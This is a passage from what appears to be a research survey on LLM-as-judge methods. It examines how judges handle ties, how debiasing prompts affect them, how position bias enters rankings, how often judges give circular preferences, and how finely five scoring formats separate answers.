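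Ties are unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. In the test with broken formatting rules, a tie counted as a failure for the scores, and their accuracy still held up. Jeong and colleagues' weighted scores hardly ever tie, yet they beat comparisons on the adversarial pairs. PRePair is even stronger evidence, because it ends with a choice between two answers, like the plain comparison and the control, so its advantage over them can't come from ties.

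None of the three studies fully controls for ties while measuring how much a distractor changes each format. Tripathi and colleagues could do so by using the probabilities they recorded to calculate unrounded average scores, then recounting the flips. *TrustJudge* gives a rough idea of the likely result, although it did not add distractors. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, scores and comparisons conflicted on 23.3% of pairs, and on 14.9% when the scores were finer and weighted by probability. By this measure, coarse scores accounted for about a third of the conflicts.

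### Features that both answers share

Some irrelevant features affect scores more than comparisons. In the formula above, a feature that both answers have to the same degree, such as a shared language, cancels out of the comparison but still affects both scores. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found in *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators* that separate scores depend substantially on the language of the answer. If a developer keeps only answers above a certain score, the share that passes can therefore differ greatly between languages.

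*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that judges still ranked the better answer at least as high as the worse one in most pairs, whatever the language. The judges appear to have scored each answer separately, so this result doesn't show how they would behave in a direct comparison. But it does show that a bias can shift all the scores in one language without changing their order much. A test that only checks which of two answers wins would miss such a bias.

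## Ties that are correct and ties that hide a difference

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) found that telling judges to ignore irrelevant features stops those features from swaying them, but that strict instructions also make judges call two answers equal when one is clearly more complete. They tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, and repeated the central part of the experiment with two smaller open-weight models. Every judge in this section is an aligned model.

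### Pairs with known differences

The irrelevant feature was decoration that looks like citations, such as source titles, bracketed references and sentence numbers. In each pair, one answer had this decoration and the other was plain. Most questions came from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining several facts. Zhao and colleagues built four kinds of pairs:

- Equivalent pairs have the same content apart from the decoration.
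- Nearly equal pairs share a final answer and the main evidence, but the plain answer explains its reasoning a little more specifically.
- Moderately different pairs share a correct final answer, but the decorated answer leaves out a necessary step. Asked where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled, both answers say Coahuila, Mexico. The decorated one cites evidence about a group called the Mascogos without linking them to the Black Seminoles.
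- Right-against-wrong pairs usually give the decorated answer a wrong conclusion. In a reversed version, the decorated answer is the right one.

Two graduate students labelled 400 of the pairs without knowing which result the researchers expected. Both judged the answers equivalent in 183 of the 200 equivalent pairs. Both preferred the plain answer in 1 of the 100 nearly equal pairs and in 91 of the 100 moderately different pairs. The paper reports no human labels for the right-against-wrong pairs, where the researchers already knew the correct answer.

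### From a plain question to an order to tie

Each judge could answer "A", "B" or "Tie", and saw every pair in both orders. The instructions came in five strengths:

| Prompt | Instruction, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Plain | Choose the better answer, or a tie if both are equally good. |
| Warning | Choose the better answer, but not merely because it looks cited or sourced. |
| Ignore citations | Ignore citations, source labels, length and polish unless they affect correctness or necessary information. |
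| Correctness first | Judge correctness first. If both are correct, more complete support or more specific reasoning can decide. |
| Strict | Choose a winner only if it is more correct. If both final answers are correct, differences in supporting detail don't count, so choose a tie. |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 picked the decorated answer in 85.8% of equivalent HotpotQA pairs, Claude in 50.9% and DeepSeek in 47.2%. Answers padded without added citations lost to the shorter ones more than 92% of the time with all three judges, so length does not explain the preference. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, answers with only source titles added won 58.8% of comparisons. The strict prompt removed the preference for decoration, and all three judges called nearly every equivalent pair a tie.

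This took little instruction, as the nearly equal pairs show. The table gives the share of comparisons that the decorated, slightly worse answer won, then the share that were ties.

| Nearly equal pairs | Plain | Warning | Ignore citations | Correctness first | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.5%; 32.2% | 0%; 78.5% | 0%; 99.5% | 0%; 99.0% | 0%; 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0%; 51.5% | 0%; 80.5% | 0%; 93.0% | 0%; 98.5% | 0%; 100% |
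| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 24.5%; 70.0% | 0%; 97.5% | 0%; 98.0% | 0%; 99.0% | 0%; 99.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, stronger prompts reduced the win rate of worse answers that were decorated from as much as 50.5% to 0%. But the mildest warning was enough to reach 0%, so on these pairs the stricter prompts only added ties.

### Real differences that became ties

On the moderately different pairs, the judges didn't need the instructions to choose the more complete answer over the decorated one. They did so at least 99.5% of the time with the plain prompt. The next table shows how often they called a tie. Nearly all their other verdicts went to the better answer.

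| Ties on moderately different pairs | Plain | Warning | Ignore citations | Correctness first | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 98.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 2.5% | 9.0% | 28.5% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.5% | 3.0% | 17.0% | 21.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% | 74.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 57.0% | 48.0% |

The strict prompt, shown in the last column, told the judges to disregard supporting detail, which was the only difference between these answers, so a tie followed the instruction. Zhao and colleagues included this prompt as a stress test, not as a recommendation. Ties in the correctness-first column are more worrying, because that prompt explicitly allowed more complete support to decide the comparison. GPT-5.5 followed both instructions closely, tying on 1% of comparisons with the correctness-first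 prompt and 98% with the strict one. Claude, DeepSeek and especially Gemma seem to have interpreted the correctness-first prompt as a reason to stop comparing once both final answers were correct.

A second set of 50 pairs used financial questions in which the decorated answer skipped a step of the arithmetic. DeepSeek was affected more than before and chose the better answer only 46% of the time with the correctness-first prompt. Claude was hardly affected, choosing the better answer 94% of the time with that prompt and 91% with a reworded version. When another rewording required a tie whenever the final answers matched, Claude tied every time. The number of differences hidden by ties therefore depends on the judge, the kind of difference and a single clause in the prompt.

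The plain answer was better in all these pairs. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the more complete answer also has the citations, which is probably more common in practice.

### Why clear errors were still caught

The tie threshold in Rao and Kupper's model explains how a judge can stop reporting moderate differences and still catch clear errors. Suppose a complete answer is 50 times as strong as an incomplete one, and a right answer 10,000 times as strong as a wrong one. The model then gives:

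| Threshold t | Complete beats incomplete | Tie | Right beats wrong | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 97% | 2% | Over 99.9% | Below 0.1% |
| 20 | 71% | 28% | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 400 | 11% | 89% | 96% | 4% |

The strengths are invented, but the lower two rows are close to Claude's results with the correctness-first and strict prompts. Zhao and colleagues report that accuracy on right-against-wrong pairs stayed high with stricter prompts, so a developer who checks a new prompt only on clear errors would see no problem. Their published figures, from 93.0% for DeepSeek to 98.0% for Claude, come from a two-step method described below.

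The verdicts that were not ties also suggest that the strict prompt raised the threshold for choosing a winner, rather than keeping the models from detecting the missing step. With that prompt, Claude still chose a winner in 22 of 200 comparisons and DeepSeek in 30, and the winner was always the more complete answer.

The mild warning worked differently. On the nearly equal pairs, the share of GPT-5.5's verdicts favoring the decorated answer fell from 50.5% to 0%, while the share favoring the plain answer rose from 17.3% to 21.5%. A higher threshold for picking a winner would have reduced both shares, so the warning must have changed how the judge compared the answers, presumably by removing the credit it gave for decoration.

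### Three meanings of a tie

Zhao and colleagues distinguish three meanings of a tie. A tie can be correct because the answers are equivalent. It can reflect justified uncertainty, when people don't reliably prefer either answer. Or it can be a loss of resolution, when people agree that one answer is better but the judge rates them as equal. Landesberg's tied scores often had the third meaning, since direct comparisons usually picked the answer ranked higher in the reference.

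A tie rate can't show whether ties are correct or hide a difference. Suppose a test has 40 equivalent pairs and 60 with a real difference. One judge ties on exactly the 40 equivalent pairs. Another ties on 10 of the equivalent pairs and 30 of the others. Both have a tie rate of 40%, but the second judge has missed half of the real differences and picked a winner in 30 equivalent pairs.

Comparing a judge's ties with human ties pair by pair is more informative. People called nine of the 100 moderately different pairs ties. With the correctness-first prompt, Claude tied in at least one order on 42 of the 100 pairs and DeepSeek on 33, but each judge's ties included only five of those nine. Random ties would have included about four for Claude and three for DeepSeek, so the judges were not picking out the doubtful cases.

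The evidence for justified uncertainty is weaker than for the other two meanings. The annotators' agreement figures imply that both called a tie on at least 92 of the 100 nearly equal pairs. That is a confident judgment that the answers are about equally good, which is close to the first meaning. Real uncertainty would show up as disagreement between people. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), for example, five people compared 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one person called a tie and the other chose a winner. When two people both chose a winner, they usually chose the same one, so they differed more in their threshold for calling a tie than in which answer they preferred.

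Even the ties on nearly equal pairs could count as lost resolution. The researchers had made the plain answer slightly more specific, and with the plain prompt Claude preferred it in 38.5% of comparisons. Claude may have noticed a real difference that the two annotators considered too small to matter. Whether the later ties were an improvement depends on whether the evaluation is meant to reward small differences.

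### Removing the presentation before comparing

Zhao and colleagues also tested a two-step remedy. The judge first reads both answers and rewrites each as a record with fixed fields: the final answer, supporting facts, links in the reasoning, missing or weak support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. The record leaves out source titles, reference marks and other decoration. In a separate call, the judge compares the two records without seeing the original answers.

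With this method, the five judges chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of comparisons on the moderately different pairs and never chose the worse one. The three commercial judges also tied on every equivalent pair. In a small tournament between four versions of a question-answering system, GPT-5.5 with the plain prompt gave the version with full answers and citations 98.2% of the available points, and the same version without citations 66.6%. With the two-step method, it gave them 83.2% and 83.0%.

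The method uses about four times as many tokens as a single call and costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much, or roughly $19 to $22 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. It may also make mistakes when it extracts the records. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that much of the judging may already happen in the first step, because the record has a field for missing support. Unlike PRePair, the method shows the judge both answers while it analyses them.

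The paper measures this recovery against the strict prompts. The one-sentence warning kept 96.5% to 100% of the correct verdicts on the same pairs, in a single call. It might be enough for many developers, although GPT-5.5 and Claude still chose a winner in about a fifth of the nearly equal comparisons. For the equivalent pairs, the paper compares only the plain, strict and two-step versions, so it's unclear whether the warning would have been enough there.

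### How often people declare ties

Votes from Chatbot Arena give a rough human baseline for tie rates. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) examined pairs of chatbots with at least 200 votes for one side or the other. The median tie rate was 11.4%, and a tenth of the pairs had rates above 22.9%. For closely matched chatbots, where the better one won at most 60% of the decided votes, the median was 21.1%. That figure is based on few pairs, since only 6 of the 34 in the paper's main analysis were that close.

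These rates fit a fairly low threshold. In Rao and Kupper's model, a tie rate of 21.1% between equal chatbots corresponds to a threshold of about 1.5. In the typical pair, the better chatbot won 82% of the decided votes, and the same threshold predicts about 15% ties for such a pair.

Other counts are higher. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that 30% to 40% of votes were draws in three datasets from the same platform. About 27% of votes were for "tie" or "both bad" in a 2025 release that Han and Kim (2026) used in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. Counting "both bad" as a tie raises the rate, which may explain part of the gap.

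Tang and colleagues also disagree with Lee about what a human tie means. Lee found that pairs tied less often when the preference for one chatbot was larger (a correlation of −0.575). Tang and colleagues found that the difference between two chatbots' ratings hardly predicted ties. The question mattered more, and ties were 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones. The results may differ because the studies compared different chatbots, and Lee's typical pair was very unevenly matched. But even a strong and a weak chatbot can both answer an easy question perfectly. A tie between those answers is correct, but it is little evidence of which chatbot is better.

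### Different judges on the same items

In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared ties far less often than people did. It declared a tie on only 4.25% of single-question votes from Chatbot Arena and missed most of the human ties.

Han and Kim had five judges from 2025 and 2026 compare answers from 4,000 votes, all selected because the person had chosen a winner. They recorded ties in from 11.6% of cases for Claude Opus 5.5 to 22.1% for GPT-6 Luna. These rates resemble the human ones only by coincidence, because the scoring rule also counted a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order of the answers. Their consistency figures imply that each judge declared a tie in both orders in at most about 1% of cases.

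The widest differences are in *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which inserted the same advertisement at different places in a chatbot's answer, with or without a label marking it as sponsored. Eight judges compared the versions on six questions, including which one kept the rest of the answer more useful and which was better overall. The table shows four of the judges. The last column gives the share of human ties, across all six questions, that the judge also called ties. Each cell gives the result for labelled ads, then for unlabelled ones.

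| Judge | Ties on usefulness | Ties on overall preference | Human ties matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8%, 3.0% | 0.4%, 0.6% | 3.6%, 3.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.4%, 56.1% | 3.4%, 3.5% | 20.1%, 31.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.3%, 79.1% | 0.2%, 2.1% | 28.4%, 27.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.9%, 91.1% | 2.7%, 1.8% | 26.5%, 38.2% |

All the judges had the same instruction to choose a tie when they were uncertain or the difference was minor, but Gemini tied on 91.1% of comparisons for one question and 1.8% for another. Calling Gemini a cautious judge or GPT-5.4 a decisive one would be misleading without naming the question. A tie on usefulness is easy to defend because the text around the advertisement was identical in both versions. But even the judges that tied most often matched well under half of the human ties.

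### Instructions, training and blame

Zhao and colleagues varied the instructions and left the models unchanged. GPT-5.5 tied on either 1% or 98% of the same comparisons, depending on a few sentences in the prompt. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found a similar effect in five open-weight models. The models named no winner in 71% to 84% of 1,000 comparisons with one prompt and in 82% to 94% with another, but they never tied with a baseline prompt that required a choice. A high tie rate in an aligned model is therefore not evidence by itself that alignment training made the model cautious.

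Training may still affect how often a model declares a tie. Zhao and colleagues also tested 1,000 pairs of equivalent answers that differed naturally in how they displayed their sources. With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 declared a tie in 6.4% of these comparisons and Claude in 77.1%. This difference must come from the models, though any part of their training could have caused it.

Ai and colleagues showed more directly that preference tuning can change how a judge uses ties. They used DPO to train the small model Qwen3-8B on human comparisons, including ties. For each tie, "Tie" was the preferred response and "A" and "B" were both rejected. The share of human ties the model matched rose from 5.8% to 20.5% with labelled advertisements, and from 22.3% to 52.5% with unlabelled ones. Its overall accuracy also rose, so it hadn't simply learned to tie more often. But the model was already aligned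 before this training, and the researchers were teaching it to reproduce human ties, not to write balanced answers.

A test of the cautious-answer hypothesis should compare base and aligned models on pairs with known differences. If the prompt tells models to tie when uncertain, an aligned model may tie more often only because it follows that instruction, which a base model might ignore. At least one version of the prompt should therefore list a tie as a possible answer without saying when to use it.

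## Full rankings of several answers

A developer can use a judge to rank three or more answers to the same question in two ways. The judge can read all the answers and print the whole order at once, such as C, A, E, B, D. Or it can compare the answers two at a time, and a program can build the order from its choices. Five answers have 120 possible orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) but form only 10 pairs. The judge's choices on those 10 pairs can come out in 1,024 ways, and only 120 of those match an order. The other 904 contain at least one circular preference, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

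### What each way costs

The cost depends on how many prompts the judge needs and how often it has to read each answer:

| Method | Five answers: prompts, answers read | Twenty answers: prompts, answers read |
|---|---|---|
| One list | 1, 5 | 1, 20 |
| Five lists, shuffled each time | 5, 25 | 5, 100 |
| Every pair once | 10, 20 | 190, 380 |
| Every pair in both orders | 20, 40 | 380, 760 |

Sorting reduces the number of comparisons because if A beats B and B beats C, A can be ranked above C without comparing them. Seven comparisons are then enough to rank five answers. A knockout tournament needs only four, but it finds only the winner. But with sorting, one wrong verdict can misplace several answers. In *AuthorityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the authority of sources, the judge scored both items in every pair. Ranking the items by their average score consistently gave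 better results than sorting them by which one scored higher in each comparison.

Long lists may not fit into one prompt. The usual solution is a sliding window, which *Precise Zero-Shot Pointwise Ranking with LLMs through Post-Aggregated Global Context Information* (Long, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes for search results. The judge ranks the passages at the bottom of the list, then an overlapping group slightly higher up, and so on to the top. With windows of 20 that move up by 10, ranking 100 passages takes nine prompts. A good passage can rise from the bottom to the top in one pass, but an error in any window can stop it.

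Long and colleagues propose an alternative that needs less computation, in which the judge compares each passage once with the same reference text, a summary of the most promising passages. They report that it clearly beat earlier ways of scoring passages separately and was competitive with comparisons that need more computation.

### Lists, pairs and scores on the same answers

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) tested all three formats on 1,313 questions from RewardBench 2. Each question had four answers, and the judge had to identify the best one, so guessing would give an accuracy of 25%. The 13 judges were instruction-tuned models with at most 8 billion parameters. They rated each answer separately, ranked all four in one output, or chose between two at a time.

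| Judge | Separate scores | One list | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.9% | 30.6% | 27.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.5% | 29.1% | 23.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.7% | 30.0% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 32.2% | 15.3% | 24.8% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 13.1% | 19.3% | 1.7% |
| Average of all 13 | 17.3% | 21.0% | 19.7% |

Lists had the best average, but the best format depended on the judge. Lists were best for five judges, separate scores for another five, and pairwise choices for three.

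All three averages are below the 25% expected from guessing. Poor judgment alone can't easily explain this, because a judge would have to recognise the best answer and avoid it to do much worse than chance. Many outputs probably contained no usable verdict, as suggested by OLMo 2 1B's 1.7% in pairwise choices and Qwen3 8B's 3.6% for lists of maths answers. The researchers limited every output to 512 tokens, which may have cut some off. If ties for first place counted as failures, they could also have lowered the results for separate scoring. The experiment therefore measured small models' ability to use each format as much as their judgment.

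The models could extract useful information from the answers in another way, by guessing the instruction behind each one. Picking the best answer by the similarity between the guessed and real instructions was correct 34.5% of the time.

Which format worked best also depended on the task. In a second test, five of the judges picked the best of up to 16 answers from the same model. Separate scores now worked better than lists or pairwise choices, which sometimes gave worse results as the number of answers grew.

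More capable judges produce better rankings. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored lunar-lander flights separately and also ranked them in groups. Flash tied 2.7% of pairs when ranking and half when scoring. Its rankings were 1.4 percentage points more accurate than Flash-Lite's, although its scores were slightly less accurate.

### The order in which the answers appear

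Position bias can take more forms in a list than in a pair, because each answer can appear in many positions. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, shuffled lists of 20 search results and counted how often a model reversed the order of two passages. Without position bias, the rate would be the same everywhere in the list. GPT-3.5 reversed pairs near the middle more often than pairs near either end, while GPT-4 reversed pairs near the end more often than pairs near the start. GPT-3.5 also reversed too few pairs overall, so its rankings stayed too close to the order it was given.

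Their remedy, permutation self-consistency, has three steps:

1. Shuffle the items and ask for a ranking.
2. Repeat this, 20 times in their experiments.
3. Find the order that disagrees least with all the rankings together.

In symbols, the final order is the σ that minimises

d(σ₁, σ) + d(σ₂, σ) + … + d(σₘ, σ)

where σ₁ to σₘ are the model's rankings and d counts the pairs that two rankings arrange in opposite ways. Suppose three shuffles produce A B C, A C B and B C A. The order A B C disagrees with them on 0, 1 and 2 pairs, a total of 3, and no other order does better. For five items, a program can simply try all 120 orders. Longer lists need cleverer algorithms.

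The table shows agreement with the correct order (Kendall's tau) for ten arithmetic expressions, ten words to alphabetise, and the scrambled sentences of a maths problem. Each cell gives the tau for a typical single ranking, then for the combination of 20 rankings.

| Model | Arithmetic | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.35, 0.53 | 0.55, 0.74 | 0.47, 0.65 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.28, 0.31 | 0.75, 0.81 | 0.61, 0.71 |
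| GPT-3.5 | 0.64, 0.75 | 0.86, 0.88 | 0.82, 0.88 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.92 | 0.88, 0.91 |

For GPT-4 on arithmetic, the method reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs from about 3.7 to 2.3 out of 45. Five shuffles gave about two thirds of the improvement that 20 gave. Raising the temperature instead of shuffling had little effect, which suggests that the gain came from varying the input order.

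Ranking search results is closer to what a judge usually does. When GPT-4 ranked 20 passages in one prompt, combining its rankings from several shuffled orders raised its score by 3.7 to 6.6 points on a 100-point measure that rewards putting relevant passages near the top. GPT-3.5 gained at most 2 points. RankVicuna, which was trained on shuffled lists, gained little and sometimes lost slightly, so training can apparently remove some of the bias from passage order. Tang and colleagues also compared GPT-4's lists with published results for pairwise choices, but those came from different models, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of format.

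The combined ranking provably approaches the true one as the number of shuffles grows, provided that each ranking gets at least some pairs right and orders the rest randomly. Real errors are often not random. For example, a judge that overrates long answers regardless of their position will do so in every shuffle, so the combined ranking will overrate them too.

### Does a disagreement show which lists need more shuffling?

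Running every list 20 times takes many model calls. A developer might instead run each list in two orders and add more only where the two rankings disagree. *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?* (Du, 2026) tested whether disagreement between two orders predicts disagreement among others. Aligned 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Mistral ranked 20-item recommendation lists, each presented in eight orders. Du measured how far apart the rankings from two of the orders were, and how far apart the rankings from four others were.

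Across lists, the correlation between these two measures ranged from −0.06 to 0.28, depending on the model and the data. It rose to 0.60–0.72 when the four orders included the original two, but most of that increase is an artefact, because the two measures then share rankings. Using four orders instead of two for the prediction clearly helped in only one of the four combinations of model and dataset. Two conflicting rankings are therefore a poor guide to which lists are unstable.

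Du also combined the rankings from four input orders and compared the result with a single ranking. With both models, combining the rankings brought the visibility of popular and less popular items closer to a target on one dataset and further from it on the other. The target concerned balance between groups of items, not ranking accuracy, so this result is consistent with the earlier gains. It shows that removing the effect of input order doesn't necessarily improve every property of a ranking.

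### How often preferences are circular

A judge's circular preference can't appear in a single ranking, only across several. If shuffling the answers produces the rankings A B C, B C A and C A B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two of the three rankings, and all three orders fit the data equally well. Pairwise choices show circular preferences directly.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, counted them in two sensitive tasks. Three aligned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families, compared homeless households by vulnerability and emergency patients by urgency. The four datasets had between 325 and 698 cases each, and the models compared a random 40% of the pairs. The researchers summarised the results with a coefficient that Kendall and Smith introduced in 1940:

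ζ = 1 − (number of circular triples / largest possible number)

A ζ of 1 means there are no circles. With many items, ζ is approximately 1 − 4r, where r is the share of triples that are circular. A judge that flips a coin for every pair has an r of 25%, because two of the eight possible outcomes for a triple's three pairs are circular.

The coefficients ranged from about 0.79 to 0.93, which means that roughly 2% to 5% of triples were circular, far below the rate expected by chance. But the 500 emergency patients form about 20.7 million triples, so roughly 400,000 to 1 million would be circular if the models compared every pair.

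Pokharel and colleagues found that the share of circular triples stayed about the same as the number of cases grew. This is expected whatever causes the errors, because they drew the smaller sets at random from the full ones, and a random sample has the same expected share of circular triples as the full set. The result therefore doesn't support their conclusion that the language models' errors don't depend on how far apart two cases are. They based that conclusion on a contrast with a standard statistical model in which the share shrinks as items are added. But it shrinks there because each new item extends the range of quality, so most triples soon contain items that are easy to tell apart.

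The model with fewer circular triples did not always have the more stable ranking. For families, Qwen had more circular triples than Llama (about 5.2% against 3.3%), yet its rankings from two separate samples of pairs agreed more closely, with a tau of 0.93 against 0.88. For young people and emergency patients, Llama again had fewer circular triples, but the two models' rankings were almost equally stable. Neither measure tests whether a ranking is right, since a judge that always preferred the older patient could score perfectly on both.

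### Do circles spoil the final order?

Circles are an unreliable warning. For example, suppose the correct order is A, B, C, D, E, a judge gets exactly one of the ten pairs wrong, and a program ranks the answers by their number of wins.

| Wrong verdict | Circular triples | Wins for A, B, C, D, E |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| C beats B | 0 | 4, 2, 3, 1, 0 |
| C beats A | 1 | 3, 3, 3, 1, 0 |
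| E beats A | 3 | 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 |

Reversing the verdict on two neighbouring answers swaps them in the ranking without creating a circle. Reversing the verdict on the best and worst answers creates three circles, but the other nine verdicts partly offset the mistake, so the win counts only produce ties at the top and bottom.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* argues that the important question is which pairs a judge gets wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both outcomes are nearly equally likely for two similar texts, so a reversed verdict is weak evidence of a fault, but it is strong evidence when the texts are very different. In a simulation where every judge agreed with human choices on 60% of pairs, those whose errors were concentrated on very different texts produced much worse rankings.

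The paper then tested six aligned models on 200 school texts that teachers had compared for readability and on 200 student essays with human grades. Gemma 3 4B gave the same verdict on only 22% of the school-text pairs when the texts swapped places, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet their final rankings were almost equally good, correlating with the teachers' ranking at 0.68 and 0.69. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, ranking quality correlated at 0.90 with consistency on very different texts, but at only 0.25 with consistency on similar texts.

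The reported rate of strict circles was 0.0% of triples for all six judges. The method probably explains part of the contrast with the households and patients. Pokharel and colleagues asked about each pair in one random order, so position bias could help create a circle. *Pair Difficulty Matters* asked in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie, which turns many potential circles into a milder pattern: A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. This pattern occurred in 4% to 29% of triples, and it can be reasonable if B lies between A and C and those two differ just enough to notice.

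The paper calls such inconsistencies a weak signal for choosing a judge. Their correlation with the quality of the ranking was −0.61, which is not negligible but is too uncertain to rely on with only 12 data points. The evidence supports checking consistency on clearly different answers first, but it doesn't show that other inconsistencies are harmless.

### Lists that contain ties

A strict ranking forces the judge to order answers that it may rate equally. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) examined how four aligned models report existing ties. The models read an imaginary person's preferences, so the correct answer was known.

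Suppose someone likes A best, then B and C equally, then D. Whether B is in their top two depends on how one breaks the tie. The researchers asked models such questions about lists of 50 items, and the models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain". In another prompt, the models had to list the person's top items without being asked about a particular one. In a third, they had to give the list and then answer "yes" or "no" about one of the tied items.

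| Model | "Uncertain", when allowed | "Yes", with "uncertain" allowed | "Yes", without "uncertain" | Kept the whole tie when listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 30% | 70% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 60% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63% | 37% | 90% | 60% |

When a model didn't keep the whole tie, it broke the tie to return exactly the requested number of items. Gemini did this every time, but it always answered "yes" when the third prompt asked about one of the tied items, so its treatment of the tie depended on the question.

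Without the "uncertain" option, nearly all the uncertain answers became "yes". GPT-5.2's share of "yes" answers rose from 37% to 90%. Someone who saw only the answers given without that option would conclude that the model was sure the item belonged. But the third prompt also asked for a list first, so the missing option may not account for the whole change.

Asking for a ranking can even lead models to add preferences that nobody stated. The researchers asked models to rank four items when the person's preferences mentioned only two. The correct response was to rank only those two. GPT-5.2, Claude and GPT-OSS never did this, and Gemini did it in at most 20% of cases. The models usually ranked all four, filling the gaps with assumptions such as alphabetical order.

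Allowing a neutral answer can also make models less accurate on questions that have a definite answer. In a related test, the models had to infer from a set of stated comparisons whether a person preferred one item to another. In the hardest version, Claude identified none of the unanswerable questions without a "not enough information" option in the prompt, and all of them with it. But the option also reduced its accuracy from 100% to 33% on answerable questions that required a chain of several comparisons. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS, which had often declined to answer those questions even without the option, also became less accurate.

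### Rankings before and after alignment training

None of these experiments compared rankings from the base and aligned versions of the same model, so it remains a conjecture that alignment training makes a model less likely to rank one answer above another.

Rankings that don't allow ties would hide such an effect, so a test would need to let both versions mark ties and give each version the same answers in several shuffled orders. If the aligned version marked more ties, the order of the answers it didn't tie would help to explain why, as with pairwise ties. If it had only become more inclined to mark ties, those answers would stay in a stable and correct order. If it had become worse at telling answers apart, their order would change more from one shuffle to the next.

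## Five formats tested on one pool of answers

Most of the experiments so far compared two or three formats. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) tested five formats on the same answers with the same judges, then used the judgments to select training data for other models. All the judges were aligned models.

### The pool, the judges and the formats

The answers came from UltraFeedback, a public collection in which several chatbots answer the same questions. The researchers took 4,000 questions with 15,406 answers, or up to four answers per question. Three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5 9B and Nemotron 3 Nano 30B) evaluated all of them in five formats:

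- Accept or reject: the judge says whether an answer is of acceptable quality.
- 1–5: the judge rates an answer from "very poor" to "excellent".
- 0–100: the judge rates an answer from "unusable" to "flawless".
- Fixed anchor: the judge compares each answer with one chosen answer to the same question (the anchor). It can call either answer much better or slightly better, or declare a tie.
- Tournament: the judge compares every pair of answers to a question once, with the same five verdicts. An answer's score is its average chance of winning, counting a strong win as 0.88, a tie as 0.5 and a strong loss as 0.12.

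The scoring prompts differed only in their last line, and the comparison prompts listed the same criteria. The judges did not reason first, and they used greedy decoding, which means they always gave their most probable verdict. Gondara and colleagues used the GPT-4 scores that come with UltraFeedback as the reference, so their results show agreement with an older model and not with people.

### The effective number of levels

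A 0–100 scale has 101 possible scores, but a judge may use only a few of them. If it gives score i to a share pᵢ of the answers, two randomly chosen answers tie with this probability:

P(tie) = Σ pᵢ²

The effective number of levels is 1 / P(tie). A judge that uses ten scores equally often has a tie probability of 10% and ten effective levels. If a judge instead gives 85 to half the answers, 70 to a quarter and 90 to a quarter, the tie probability is 37.5%, so its three scores give only about 2.7 effective levels.

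Each cell in the table gives the results for DeepSeek, Qwen and Nemotron, in that order. The last column shows how often at least two answers to a question tied for the top score, in which case a program choosing the best answer has to pick among them at random.

| Format | Random answers that tie | Effective levels | Questions with a tie for first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50%, 51%, 58% | 2.0, 2.0, 1.7 | 78%, 77%, 78% |
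| 1–5 | 24%, 30%, 26% | 4.2, 3.3, 3.8 | 60%, 64%, 66% |
| 0–100 | 14%, 10%, 12% | 7.0, 9.9, 8.2 | 45%, 40%, 47% |
| Fixed anchor | 37%, 26%, 32% | 2.7, 3.9, 3.2 | 23%, 36%, 67% |
| Tournament | 7%, 4%, 5% | 13.8, 27.7, 19.7 | 5%, 10%, 4% |

The 0–100 scale had 7 to 10 effective levels, about two to three times as many as the 1–5 scale. The range in the paper's abstract is 7 to 12 because it also includes an entropy-based measure, which gives slightly higher values.

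The judges used 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores, and used most of them rarely. DeepSeek gave 70% of the answers a score of 85, 75, 45 or 65. Ties on these four scores account for at least 12.3 percentage points of its 14.3% tie rate. The number of distinct scores is also an unreliable measure because it depends on the size of the pool. In samples of a third of the answers, DeepSeek used about 28 distinct scores instead of 37, while its effective number of levels stayed at 7.0.

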